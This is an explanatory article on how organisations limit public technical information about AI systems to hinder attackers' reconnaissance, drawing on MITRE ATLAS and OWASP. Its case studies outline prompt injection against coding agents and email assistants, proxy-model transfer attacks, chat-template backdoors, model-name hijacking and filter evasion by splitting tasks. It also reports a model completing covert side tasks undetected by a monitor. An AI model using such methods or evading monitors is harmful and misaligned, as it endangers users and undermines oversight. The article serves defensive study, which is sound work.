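# Limiting public information about deployed AI systems to hinder attackers' reconnaissance

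## What reconnaissance against an AI system is, and what the defence asks

Limiting public information is a security measure in which the organisation that builds or runs a deployed AI system publishes fewer technical facts about it, so that attackers have less information to plan with. These facts include which model the system runs, what data the model was trained on, which tools it can call and which software serves it. They appear in research papers, product pages, phone app files and server responses, and the people who put them there seldom had attackers in mind.

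### How an attacker prepares

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target to plan or tailor an attack. It is one of sixteen tactics, meaning an attacker's broad aims, in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques, case studies and mitigations for AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says an attacker can use the results to find copies of the system's models or data, choose which AI capability to target, fit an attack to the particular model, or decide where to look next.

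Suppose a bank runs two AI systems, a model that flags fraudulent payments and a chatbot that answers customers. In passive reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information without contacting the target, for example by reading a conference paper in which the bank's data scientists describe the fraud model. Active reconnaissance means probing the target. The attacker might write to the bank's customer-service address and study the reply for signs that an AI agent (a language model able to act through software tools) is handling the inbox. Publishing less gives a passive attacker less to find, but an active one can keep probing for as long as the system answers. Passive reconnaissance is also harder to notice, although MITRE points out that an organisation hosting its own files can learn something about who downloads them.

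Much of what the attacker collects is metadata, meaning information about the system rather than its normal output, such as a software version number in a server's reply. Some comes from public artifacts, files or records that anyone can obtain, such as the bank's phone app with a small model packed inside. Both help the attacker map the attack surface, which is all the points at which an attacker can act on the system. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for assessing the security of AI systems, divides a system into four elements: the environment (network, computing and storage), the platform (application software, AI software and operating system), the model, and the data for training and tuning it. Under this division, the bank's attack surface extends from the chat window to the supplier of its training data, though an outsider who doesn't know of the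 supplier is unlikely to start there.

The attacker's knowledge also decides which kinds of attack are possible. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. SC Media reported that an earlier edition of its guide divided them into white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its architecture (the design of the network) and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and can calculate which small change to a payment record would change the verdict from "fraud" to "legitimate". A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system, such as the preprocessing steps that turn a raw payment into the numbers the model reads. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, such as by making small test payments and noting which go through. MITRE rates white-box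 attacks the most effective. It describes black-box attacks as generally weaker and in need of more queries, which the victim may be monitoring.

An attacker without a copy of the model can practise offline on a similar one, called a proxy model. According to MITRE, the attacker can train a proxy on material gathered about the target, train it on the target's answers to a long series of queries, or download a ready-made model. If the bank's paper names a public dataset of card payments, the attacker can train their own fraud detector on the same data. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an input against the proxy and then uses it on the real target. In the bank's case, the attacker disguises a payment until their own detector passes it, then sends it to the bank. MITRE expects the attack to carry over if the proxy is close enough to the target, so a published fact about architecture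 or training data can help an attacker who can't get the model itself.

With language models the attacker wants other facts, because a common attack is prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker benefits from knowing where the model reads, what its operator has told it and what it can do. In one ATLAS case study, researchers examined Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's model Claude in response to events on the code-hosting site GitHub. They started with its code and a software kit that it uses. Although the kit was obfuscated, they worked out how the agent's tools ran and where the security boundaries lay. They found that commands could run in an isolated environment stripped of secrets, but the built-in file reader ran outside that isolation. They also established which events triggered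 the agent and what text it then read. Only after this did they write the injected text, and in a laboratory set-up the agent disclosed a secret access key.

### The mitigation in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE calls the defence "Limit Public Release of Information" (AML.M0000). It created the entry in April 2023 and last revised it in July 2026. MITRE mainly advises organisations to limit the technical information they release about their "AI stack", the models, data and software behind their products or services.

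MITRE also suggests that organisations consider limiting what they release about their physical locations, researcher names and department structures, since outsiders may infer techniques, model architectures or datasets from them. For example, an attacker can search for publications by people who work at the target. A staff page that lists the machine-learning team gives the attacker names to search for, and the papers can reveal the model architecture.

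MITRE classes the mitigation as policy and places it in the earliest phase of a system's life, when an organisation is still working out its business need and its data. The timing makes sense because a published paper is hard to withdraw. MITRE does not specify how much information is too much.

The entry has links to fifteen attack techniques and sub-techniques, each with a line of advice. They fall into nine groups.

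| What the attacker looks for or builds | Entries in ATLAS | MITRE's advice, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | Search Open Technical Databases | Limit the connection between published approaches and the data, models and algorithms in production |
| Vulnerability analysis | Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Hold back details that let attackers match public research on weaknesses to the deployed system |
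| Public artifacts | Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Keep sensitive information out of the metadata of deployed systems and public applications |
| Websites | Search Victim-Owned Websites; Search Open Websites/Domains | Restrict technical facts about products and organisational facts about the teams behind them |
| App repositories | Search Application Repositories | Keep sensitive information out of application metadata |
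| Proxy models | Create Proxy AI Model; Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts; Use Pre-Trained Model | Release less about the model and its training data, so that proxies are less accurate |
| Retrieval sources | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Withhold documentation that identifies data sources, indexes and retrieval architecture |
| System information | Discover LLM System Information | Withhold prompt templates, model configuration and architecture details |
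| Agent configuration | Discover AI Agent Configuration; Tool Definitions; Activation Triggers; Call Chains | Limit disclosure of tools, services, trigger events and the paths by which text reaches code that executes |

A retrieval source is a document store that a language model searches to answer a request. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who can identify the store can try to plant text in it. System information includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Operators usually hide this prompt from users. An activation trigger is anything that starts an agent working, such as an incoming email.

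The row on vulnerability analysis differs from the others because the defender cannot withhold the damaging information. Academics and hobbyists publish the weaknesses of common models, and many products share those weaknesses because they run on the same few models. MITRE notes that attackers can look for a weakness in a model through their own access to it, then target applications that use it. The defender can withhold only which model an application uses.

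An attacker can learn about a language model or agent by reading documents or by querying the system, and withholding documents blocks only the first route. MITRE records that an attacker may obtain an agent's configuration by prompting the agent, and may extract a system prompt through conversation. The fifteen entries also omit active scanning and training a proxy on the target's answers, two techniques that depend on contact with the target and that publishing less does little to prevent.

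How seriously to take each entry depends partly on the evidence that attackers use the technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the strength of this evidence, "technique maturity", with three values. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic trial, such as an exercise by a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to test it. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalogue by this label and that MITRE issues new versions monthly, so a label may change quickly.

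Thirteen of the fifteen entries are labelled Demonstrated. Using a ready-made model as a proxy is labelled only Feasible, and acquiring public artifacts is labelled Realized. This is reasonable evidence that public information can play a part in attacks on AI systems. It is much weaker evidence for the defence, because the labels describe the attack techniques, not the mitigation. A technique can be Realized even if the attacker would have done just as well without it. The links between AML.M0000 and the fifteen entries offer advice but no estimate of how many attacks it would prevent.

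### Withholding files and blurring outputs

AML.M0001, "Limit Model Artifact Release", is one of two other ATLAS mitigations that are easy to confuse with this one, AML.M0000. It covers the release of data, algorithms, model architectures and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) that are in production or resemble what is in production. A bank follows AML.M0000 when it declines to say which open model its chatbot uses, and AML.M0001 when it also declines to upload its own adapted version of that model. AML.M0001 also guards against some harms that have nothing to do with learning about the target. For example, an attacker could poison a published dataset by tampering with it before a model trains on it.

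AML.M0002, "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation", applies once the system is answering queries. It covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score things, and recommends returning no more than the application needs. The bank's fraud model could return "declined" without its confidence score of 93.7 per cent. Exact scores help an attacker copy the model or see whether a modified payment is getting closer to acceptance, so this mitigation applies to the replication and black-box attacks that AML.M0000 does not cover.

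The mitigations partly overlap. A diagram of a model's architecture in a research paper counts as technical information under AML.M0000 and as a project detail under AML.M0001. Only one technique, the creation of a proxy model, appears under all three mitigations, which makes sense because an attacker can build one from a description, from files or from the model's answers. An organisation that cuts off one of these sources may push the attacker towards another.

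### OWASP's version, and the weighing it requires

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free advice on protecting software, recommends a similar measure in *General controls*, part of its guide to AI security. The control, called DISCRETE, is to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. OWASP explains the reasoning more fully than MITRE does: attackers use such details to select and tailor their attacks, so giving them fewer details lowers the probability that an attack succeeds.

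OWASP wants organisations to treat technical details as an asset, as they already treat customer records. This means classifying the details, including them in risk analysis, writing a policy for them and teaching staff about it. The policy would cover internal documents as well as publications. OWASP gives three examples: considering the risk before publishing technical articles about the system, minimising technical details in model output (which overlaps with AML.M0002), and taking into account, when choosing a model, the advantage of technology that attackers know less well. That last advantage disappears once attackers learn the technology, and relying on it is in tension with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

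OWASP requires organisations to weigh DISCRETE against a separate control on AI transparency, a condition absent from MITRE's entry. The transparency control may require them to be more open about technical aspects of the model. OWASP advises minimising the information that helps attackers "while being transparent", but this does not resolve the conflict, because the same sentence in a document can be equally useful to an attacker and an auditor.

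Whether to withhold a fact therefore depends on three things. The first is how much the fact helps an attacker. The address of a research office probably helps very little, but an attacker who learns that a chatbot reads every incoming complaint form knows where to place an injected instruction.

The value of withholding a fact also depends on how likely the attacker is to get it anyway. Kressel and colleagues are notably cautious on this point for authors working within MITRE. They write that "open-source reconnaissance is difficult to prevent", meaning reconnaissance from openly available sources, and they count it among the risks that remain after an organisation has applied its security controls. They also warn that academic papers can reveal how a model functions, and that routine use can reveal sensitive information about it through authorised channels.

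The last quantity is the value of publication to everyone else, including customers, outside researchers and regulators. Withholding a fact is easiest to justify when the fact would greatly help attackers, is hard to find by other means and is of little use to the public. Many facts do not meet all three conditions. The name of the underlying model, for example, connects a product to all the published research on that model's weaknesses, but attackers may be able to work it out by fingerprinting, which means identifying the model behind a service from its behaviour. Customers also need the name to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product.

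## What model cards, papers and documentation give an attacker

The name of the underlying model usually appears in a longer public description. Many developers publish a model card, which describes a model's uses, tests and limitations, or a system card, which does the same for a whole AI system. They write these documents for customers, auditors and outside researchers, but attackers can also read them and find in one place information they would otherwise have to search for in papers, blogs and code.

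How much a field helps an attacker depends on the system and the attack. The bank in the earlier example might publish one model card for its fraud model and another for its chatbot. An attacker trying to get a stolen-card payment past the fraud model will look for the training data, the error rates and the score at which the bank blocks a payment. Someone trying to take over the chatbot will look for the underlying model, the filters around it and the sources it reads text from.

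### The fields of a model card

MITRE does not rate these fields separately. The ratings in the table are based on how each attack works, and they apply to an attacker who can also use the system as an ordinary customer.

| Field | Attack it helps | How it helps | Size of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Building a proxy; prompt injection | The attacker practises on the same model, or looks up weaknesses that others have published for that version | Large if anyone can download the model, otherwise moderate |
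| Architecture | Building a proxy | The attacker gives the proxy the same design, so attacks on it are likelier to transfer | Moderate |
| Training data | Building a proxy; poisoning | The attacker trains on the same data, or tampers with a source that the developer will use again | Large for a named public dataset, slight for a broad category |
| Preprocessing | Evading a classifier | The attacker learns what the system discards before the model sees it, and hides the incriminating part there | Moderate |
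| Intended and excluded uses | Evading a classifier; prompt injection | The attacker looks for inputs that the developer did not plan or test for | Slight |
| Error rates by subgroup | Evading a classifier | The attacker moves to the group in which the model misses most | Moderate if the attacker can choose the group |
| Decision thresholds | Evading a classifier | The attacker knows what score an input must stay below | Slight alone, large if the attacker can see scores |
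| Known limitations | Evading a classifier; prompt injection | The attacker starts from a weakness that the developer has already found | Large if specific and unfixed, slight if generic |
| Safety filters | Prompt injection; evading a classifier | The attacker rehearses against the same filter, or uses a route that it does not check | Large for a named filter that anyone can download, slight for a general description |

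Knowing the base model helps an attacker because, as MITRE notes, organisations often take an open model architecture and train it on their own data. The attacker can start from the same architecture and practise offline. If the base is a closed commercial model, the attacker can't practise offline but can open an account with the supplier and practise on the model through that.

In one ATLAS case, researchers trying to fool commercial translation services read published papers to learn which datasets and architectures the services used, and gathered similar ones. They then translated many sentences through a public application, trained a copy of the model on the results and used the copy to craft misleading inputs. These inputs also made the real services change targeted words, produce vulgar output or drop sentences. The papers shortened the search for a suitable design, but the researchers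 also needed the services' translations to train the copy, so the case does not show how much the papers alone helped.

The replication of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, relied more on documentation. Researchers took the dataset details, architecture and training settings from public documentation, rebuilt the dataset by hand and adapted a similar public model called Grover. Their copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets, and none of the steps that MITRE records involved querying the original. But GPT-2 was small enough that the researchers could train their copy with academic access to a research cloud. The same level of documentation would not let a small team replicate a current frontier model.

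Naming a training dataset can help an attacker with poisoning as well as with proxies. Developers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the items separately. MITRE describes how an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and replace the original items with poisoned ones. An attacker who finds the dataset's name in a model card knows which list to study. The tampering affects only models trained on the data afterwards, so the disclosure matters most when the developer plans to download the same dataset again for the model's next version.

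Preprocessing tends to get less attention than training data, but knowing about it can let an attacker bypass the model altogether. If the bank discloses that its fraud model reads only the first 200 characters of a payment description, a fraudster can put the revealing words after that point without building a proxy. An attacker would often combine knowledge of the inputs with other methods, as researchers did when they tested a detector for malware traffic. They found a representative approach in a preprint, trained a proxy on about 60 million packet headers (the control information that accompanies web traffic) and removed header fields that malware does not normally need. After further rounds of queries, the detector classified the altered traffic as benign with more than 80 per cent confidence.

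An attacker can also use error rates by subgroup without crafting an input. If the bank reports that its model misses 3 per cent of fraudulent payments at supermarkets and 12 per cent at online ticket sellers, a fraudster will buy tickets. A breakdown by the cardholder's age is less useful to someone with a single stolen card, but a fraudster with thousands of cards can choose those from the age group where the model misses the most fraud. The share of honest customers whose payments the bank wrongly blocks is important to anyone checking for discrimination, and it is much less useful to a fraudster than the share of fraud that gets through.

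A decision threshold is of little use to an attacker who cannot see scores. Scores helped researchers evade a malware detector made by the security company Cylance. The researchers began with public talks and patent filings about the detector, but got the decisive facts from the product itself. They turned on its detailed logging, which exposed the scores, and used these to work out which attributes of a file counted for or against it. They also discovered a second model that, if it rated a file as safe, overrode the first. By adding attributes of harmless files to malware, they got it past the detector.

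Descriptions of limitations and filters vary most in how much they reveal. "The model can make mistakes" is too general to help either an attacker or a business that uses the model. If a developer writes that the chatbot's filter checks customers' messages but not the documents the chatbot retrieves, an attacker knows where to place an injected instruction, and a business that uses the chatbot knows which documents to keep out. Naming the filter can be just as revealing. If anyone can download it, an attacker can test wordings against it offline until one passes, and the business won't see the failed attempts.

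The base model, the dataset and the preprocessing steps might each give an attacker a modest advantage, but an attacker who knows all three has nearly enough information to build a proxy for the model. Reviewers who clear each field of a model card separately can therefore underestimate how much the whole card reveals.

### Lapsed model names

Publishing a model's name can also expose its users to an attack on their supply chain, the outside components they use to build their systems. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) demonstrated such an attack in *Model Namespace Reuse* for Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. ATLAS lists it as case AML.CS0065.

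The attack exploits the naming system of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Each model's full name combines its author's name and its title, and developers put the full name in their code to download the model. When an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name. An attacker who does so can upload a malicious model under the old title. Code that still uses the model's full name then downloads the attacker's version.

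If an author deletes their Hugging Face account, the model disappears and requests for it fail until someone takes over the name, which may warn users that something is wrong. If the author transfers the model to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so users see no interruption and have no reason to check their code. Once an attacker registers the old author name, the redirection stops and those requests return the attacker's malicious model instead.

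Saraf and Balassiano looked for vulnerable names among the publicly listed models that Google's Vertex AI offered for direct deployment from Hugging Face, checking whether each model's author still existed. Several authors no longer did, although Vertex AI still listed their models as verified. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of these names and uploaded a model containing code that would open a connection back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the deployed endpoint's permissions and, through them, initial access to a user's Azure environment.

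Saraf and Balassiano searched code on GitHub and found thousands of vulnerable projects, some of them well known. Lapsed names appeared in model cards, documentation, example notebooks and default settings. Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, also offered several vulnerable models, so people could be at risk without using Hugging Face directly. Saraf and Balassiano removed the malicious code after their demonstrations. They had told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed.

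Public references clearly helped the researchers find targets, but withholding them would be a poor defence. Users need a model's name to download it, and the name has to appear in the catalogues and code they rely on. Saraf and Balassiano recommend remedies that leave the name public: a developer can tie the code to one exact version of the model, keep a checked copy in trusted storage, or scan the code for lapsed names. A bank that runs its own checked copy can publish the model's name without exposing itself to this attack.

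An attacker can also imitate a model whose author is still active. In another ATLAS case, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered a chat template, the part of a model package that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. The altered template added hidden instructions when a chosen trigger appeared, without changing the model's weights (its learned parameters). The attack worked on eighteen models from seven families. It required victims to download the altered package, so an attacker would want to know which packages people use and whether they keep the supplied template. The name of a base model provides part of this information.

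### Papers, blogs and job advertisements

Research papers can give an attacker more than a model card does because their authors want others to be able to repeat the work. A good methods section covers architecture, data, preprocessing and training settings in detail. These details help an attacker a lot if the organisation runs the system the paper describes. Often it runs something else or has changed the system since, and an outsider may be unable to tell. MITRE's advice to limit the connection between published methods and production systems depends on that uncertainty. The bank's data scientists could publish their fraud-detection method without saying whether the bank uses it.

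A paper may also lead an attacker to a usable model. In one ATLAS case, researchers read papers on detecting the domain names that malware generates to contact its controllers. They then obtained a public detection model that caught more than 70 per cent of the names from 16 families of malware. Inserting a single string into each name cut the detection rate to below 25 per cent for all 16. A company's private detector of the same type might have done better or worse than this public model.

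Engineering blogs usually contain less theory than papers and more detail about the running system. MITRE expects them to reveal which technologies and frameworks a system uses, and possibly something about how outsiders can reach the model. It labels searching preprint repositories Demonstrated, but searching blogs and journals only Feasible. Journals and preprint repositories often carry the same papers, so the labels probably depend more on which cases MITRE has collected than on any difference in danger.

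Framework names help an attacker because a flaw in a framework can affect every product that uses it in the same way. In May 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a flaw in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building AI agents. If an agent used a particular search plugin with a particular data store, a single injected prompt could run code on the machine hosting the agent. A blog post that named all three components would have marked its author's company as a likely target until the company installed the fix.

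Job advertisements generally help attackers only slightly. An advertisement for an engineer with Semantic Kernel experience suggests that the employer uses the framework or plans to, but it seldom includes the version or the plugins. An attacker with many possible targets could use such advertisements to decide which companies to examine first. Applicants need to know what skills the job requires, so leaving out version numbers and the names of security products hinders recruitment less than leaving out the framework.

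### Retrieval sources and agent tools

For an attacker planning a prompt injection, a description of what the system reads can be more useful than its entire model card. The description helps a lot when outsiders can write to the source. If a bank explains that its chatbot searches a public help forum, for example, anyone with a forum account may be able to attack the chatbot by posting there. If the chatbot reads only manuals that bank staff have approved, the attacker needs to get into the bank's systems first, so the disclosure makes little difference.

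Withholding the description of a data source may achieve little when the source is obvious from what the product does. Researchers at Aim Labs sent an email containing hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. Copilot automatically added the email to its searchable store, retrieved it during a later request and followed the instructions. MITRE's account of the attack begins with the researchers writing the injected text and includes no reconnaissance step. Customers could hardly use Copilot without knowing that it reads email.

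A tool definition describes an action that an agent can take and the information it needs to take it. Published definitions show an attacker what an injected instruction could accomplish, such as sending an email, changing a calendar or reading a file. They also supply the names and parameters that make the instruction more likely to work. A definition helps an attacker much more if the tool can move data out of the system than if it only looks up the weather. According to MITRE, configuration files may contain passwords or keys for outside services as well as the tool list and system prompt. This makes them riskier than tool definitions, because an attacker who finds a valid key may not need prompt injection.

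The study of Claude Code Action (ATLAS case AML.CS0067) shows how a skilled reader can use public code to plan an attack. Microsoft's researchers learned from the code which tool ran outside the isolation, then wrote an instruction worded as a routine compliance check. They placed it in the kind of GitHub content that outsiders can post, such as an issue or a comment. The agent disclosed the key in an altered form that triggered neither a refusal from the model nor GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets.

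Knowing the code helped the researchers greatly, and Anthropic's obfuscation of part of it did not stop them. They reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and six days later Anthropic blocked the tool's access to the sensitive files. The code would have guided an attacker, but it also allowed outsiders to find the flaw and get it fixed. The case doesn't show whether criminals would have found the flaw first, or how long it would have lasted in a closed product. Outsiders can study closed products too. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach identified the tools available to Google's Gemini by probing its interfaces.

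### What frontier developers publish

The largest AI developers publish a lot about how their models behave and much less about how they built them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Fable is the version for general use, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic has since issued a newer card, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page refers readers to that card for evaluation methods.

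| Field | What Anthropic publishes about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Base model and version | Both are configurations of one new model and have identical weights |
| Architecture | Nothing in the account of training |
| Training data | Broad categories, the name of Anthropic's web crawler and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 |
| Preprocessing | Removal of duplicates and classification of data, without details |
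| Intended and excluded uses | A usage policy, and an account of which cybersecurity tasks Fable permits or blocks |
| Error rates by subgroup | Rates of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, with notes on the weakest subject areas |
| Decision thresholds | No cut-off score in the description of the cybersecurity filter |
| Known limitations | Many, including specific weaknesses compared with earlier models |
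| Safety filters | The filter's two stages, an outline of its training and the results of attempts to defeat it |

Anthropic gives no reason for leaving the architecture out of its account of training. It calls the training data a "proprietary mix", which suggests commercial confidentiality more than fear of attack. The practice is not new. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the previous version's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Whatever the motive, these omissions leave an attacker with little information for building a proxy.

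The card does contain an explicit refusal to disclose, but it concerns evidence about the model, not one of the fields above. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out AI research. To gain confidence in its estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities, METR used another source of information "which we are not able to disclose at this time". Readers therefore cannot fully check that estimate, and METR did not explain why it could not disclose the source.

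Anthropic is much more open about its filters. A probe, a small detector that examines the model's internal activity, screens all of Fable's traffic for signs of cybersecurity work. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the outputs of both determine whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Fable will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more useful to attackers. An attacker can learn the general design and which requests to avoid from this information, but doesn't get the filter itself or its threshold, so they can't test attacks offline.

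The test results suggest that a filter can remain strong after its developer has described it in outline. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits, and did not get a complete one from Fable alone. In four sessions the testers got an exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts and using a less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic publishes this method in general terms, without the prompts, which shows customers how the protection can fail and gives attackers an idea that most experienced ones would already have. The tests did not compare attackers who had read the filter's description with attackers who had not, so they cannot show that publishing it was harmless.

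Some of the limitations are more specific. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Claude Opus 5 model, which gives an attacker an approach to try. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests sent through the programming interface, against 99.53 per cent on the consumer website, where the model has extra safety instructions. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional filters it uses in production, so an attacker would probably succeed less often than these figures suggest. The figures still show which route is weaker, which businesses building on the interface also need to know.

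Anthropic names the model behind its main offline monitor, a system that checks the model's activity for hidden misbehaviour. In tests, Mythos 5.1 completed a covert side task without being caught by this monitor in 22 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning turned off and 13.9 per cent with it on. Publishing these figures could help an attacker, but outsiders could not otherwise judge Anthropic's claim that its oversight is adequate, and a would-be attacker has no direct access to the monitor.

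In the June 2026 card for Fable 5, the model's predecessor, Anthropic announced a new safeguard that would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without users noticing. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Concealing when the safeguard acted would have denied evaders the feedback they need to test new wordings, but it would also have kept honest users from knowing why an answer was poor. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model, in line with Fable 5's other safeguards.

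OpenAI spreads its information over several documents. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union's AI Act, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, so there is no public parent model for an attacker to download. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the next day, 3 September. Six days later it expanded its account of the limitations, warning that seeing no failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. This warning helps readers weigh the test results but is of almost no use to an attacker.

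OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker can infer that an account with a clean history may be refused less often than one with a record of suspicious requests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images. The threshold and error rates in such a card need particular care, because exact figures are more useful to people trying to evade the classifier than to most other readers.

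## What shipped apps and running servers reveal

An organisation that publishes no model card still reveals technical facts through the software it ships and runs. Any customer of a bank, for example, can unpack its phone app and look at the files inside, and anyone on the internet can connect to its public servers and read the replies. Much of this information comes from build tools and default settings, so it may become public without anyone at the bank deciding to publish it.

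### Models inside phone apps

Many apps run a small model on the phone, which works without a connection and keeps the user's data off the developer's servers. But the developer has to send the model to every user, including any who want to attack it.

An attacker's search can begin in the app store. In one case MITRE describes (AML.CS0013), researchers searched Google Play for apps likely to contain deep learning models. They looked through the apps' code for terms and file types associated with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. They found 54 apps vulnerable to their attack, including some for recognising banknotes, checking faces and managing money. The attack added a hidden trigger to the model, so victims would have had to install an altered copy of the app.

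A model file is easy to recognise. It usually has a characteristic extension, and its first few bytes identify the format even if the developer renames the file. Its name can also reveal the base model. One app had a file called "mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant.tflite", which gives the architecture (MobileNet, a Google design for phones), its version and the size of the images it reads.

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, developed a way to find the base model even when the file name gives no clue. They wrote out each model as a sequence of layers, with each layer's name, dimensions and data type. Then they found the longest sequence of matching layers that two models had in common, in the same order, and calculated:

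structural similarity = 2 × matching layers ÷ total layers in both models

If the bank's model had 32 layers and a public model had 30, and 28 of them matched, the similarity would be 56 ÷ 62, or about 90 per cent. For pairs that scored at least 80 per cent, they also compared the learned parameters layer by layer and divided the longest run of identical layers by the number of layers compared. A long run suggests that the developer kept most of a public model and retrained only the last layers for a new task, a common form of fine-tuning.

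Renaming the layers would defeat the structural comparison, which counts two layers as matching only if their names also match. Renaming would not change the parameters, so an attacker could still compare those directly.

Huang and colleagues collected 62,822 Android apps and found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of them. Of these models, 182 were identical copies from a Google toolkit. Among the other 85 models, 43 (50.59 per cent) were more than 80 per cent similar in structure to a model in TensorFlow Hub, Google's public model library. The paper's results give the same percentage, but its introduction and conclusion give 61.18 per cent.

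Huang and Chen (2022) explain in *Smart App Attack* why a proxy was still useful to an attacker who had extracted the app's own model. TensorFlow Lite had no working official tool for converting a model back into the form that developers train, so the attacker could read the parameters and run the model but could not directly apply the standard white-box methods to it. The attacker could instead use those methods to craft images against the public base model, then transfer the images to the app.

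Huang and colleagues tested this on ten apps whose models all derived from MobileNet. For each app, they found ten images online, altered them with eleven attack methods and gave them to the app's model. For comparison, they prepared images against randomly chosen public models.

The paper describes all ten apps as successfully attacked because each app's model misclassified at least some of the altered images. Knowing the base model roughly tripled the average success rate, from 7 per cent with a random model to 23 per cent, but most attempts still failed. Images prepared against a random model never fooled six of the ten apps.

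Success also varied widely between apps, averaging 4 per cent against one that judged whether fruit had gone bad and 57 per cent against one that identified skin cancers. The fruit model was 30 per cent similar to its base, and the skin cancer model 98 per cent. Across the ten apps, the correlation between similarity and success was 0.93. The sample is small, and with ten images per app, a single image changes a success rate by ten percentage points. The pattern is still plausible, because a developer who retrains only the last layer leaves the attacker a proxy nearly identical to the target.

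### A closer proxy

In their follow-up, Huang and Chen built a proxy that resembled the target more closely than the base model did. They used the parameter comparison to work out which layers the developer had left unchanged, then retrained the base model in the same way to recognise one category, such as a particular traffic sign. For this training, they used only images that the app's own model classified correctly.

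In laboratory tests, attacks using the closer proxy fooled the target model with 72 per cent of traffic-sign images, compared with 34 per cent for attacks using the unmodified base model. For flower images, the figures were 38 and 14 per cent. The attacker knew the base model in both conditions, so the difference shows the value of the additional details inside the file.

Huang and Chen then collected 63,112 apps from Google Play and found 53 with models fine-tuned from public ones. They successfully attacked 38 of these, or 71.7 per cent. Because this rate counts apps rather than attack images, it does not mean that attacks had become three times as effective since the first study.

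Defenders can learn from why some attacks failed. Some apps lacked a label file, the list of categories a model can recognise, so Huang and Chen could not choose a category to attack. The paper does not report how many attacks this prevented, and a persistent attacker could still try to work out the categories by running the model on sample images. For some rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, Huang and Chen could not gather enough images to train a proxy.

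These figures describe apps from several years ago, so they don't measure the share of today's apps that are vulnerable. The mechanism still applies wherever a developer ships a lightly modified public model. The bank would therefore gain little by leaving the base model's name out of its documentation if its app contained enough information to identify that model.

### Encryption and AI-assisted reverse engineering

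Developers can encrypt a model file, but the app has to decrypt the model before running it. In March 2025, researchers at the security company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android, a case that MITRE lists as AML.CS0058. Some models were unencrypted files in the app package, others were inside its compiled code, and others were encrypted on disk. They extracted the first two groups by examining the app's files. For the encrypted models, they monitored the running app and captured each one after the app decrypted it.

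The recovered models performed tasks such as detecting faces and objects, estimating depth and judging image quality. MITRE says an attacker who had them could craft misleading images with full knowledge of the model, but the case records no such attack on Google Photos. Skyld's staff also studied SafetyCore, an Android system service that detects sensitive images. Their paper, *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025), showed that an attacker could extract the service's model and use it to bypass detection.

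Skyld has a commercial interest in these findings. According to World AI Cannes, an AI trade event, the company sells software to protect models on devices from reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. That is a reason to be cautious about how common or serious the problem is, but not to doubt that the researchers obtained the models.

Packaging once protected models partly because extracting them took time and skill. In 2021, finding an unencrypted file was already simple enough to automate across tens of thousands of apps, but capturing an encrypted model required someone who could study a running program. Converting a phone model back into trainable form was also difficult. Huang and Chen wrote in 2022 that an attacker could list conversion rules by hand, but that the rules would not work generally and would soon be out of date.

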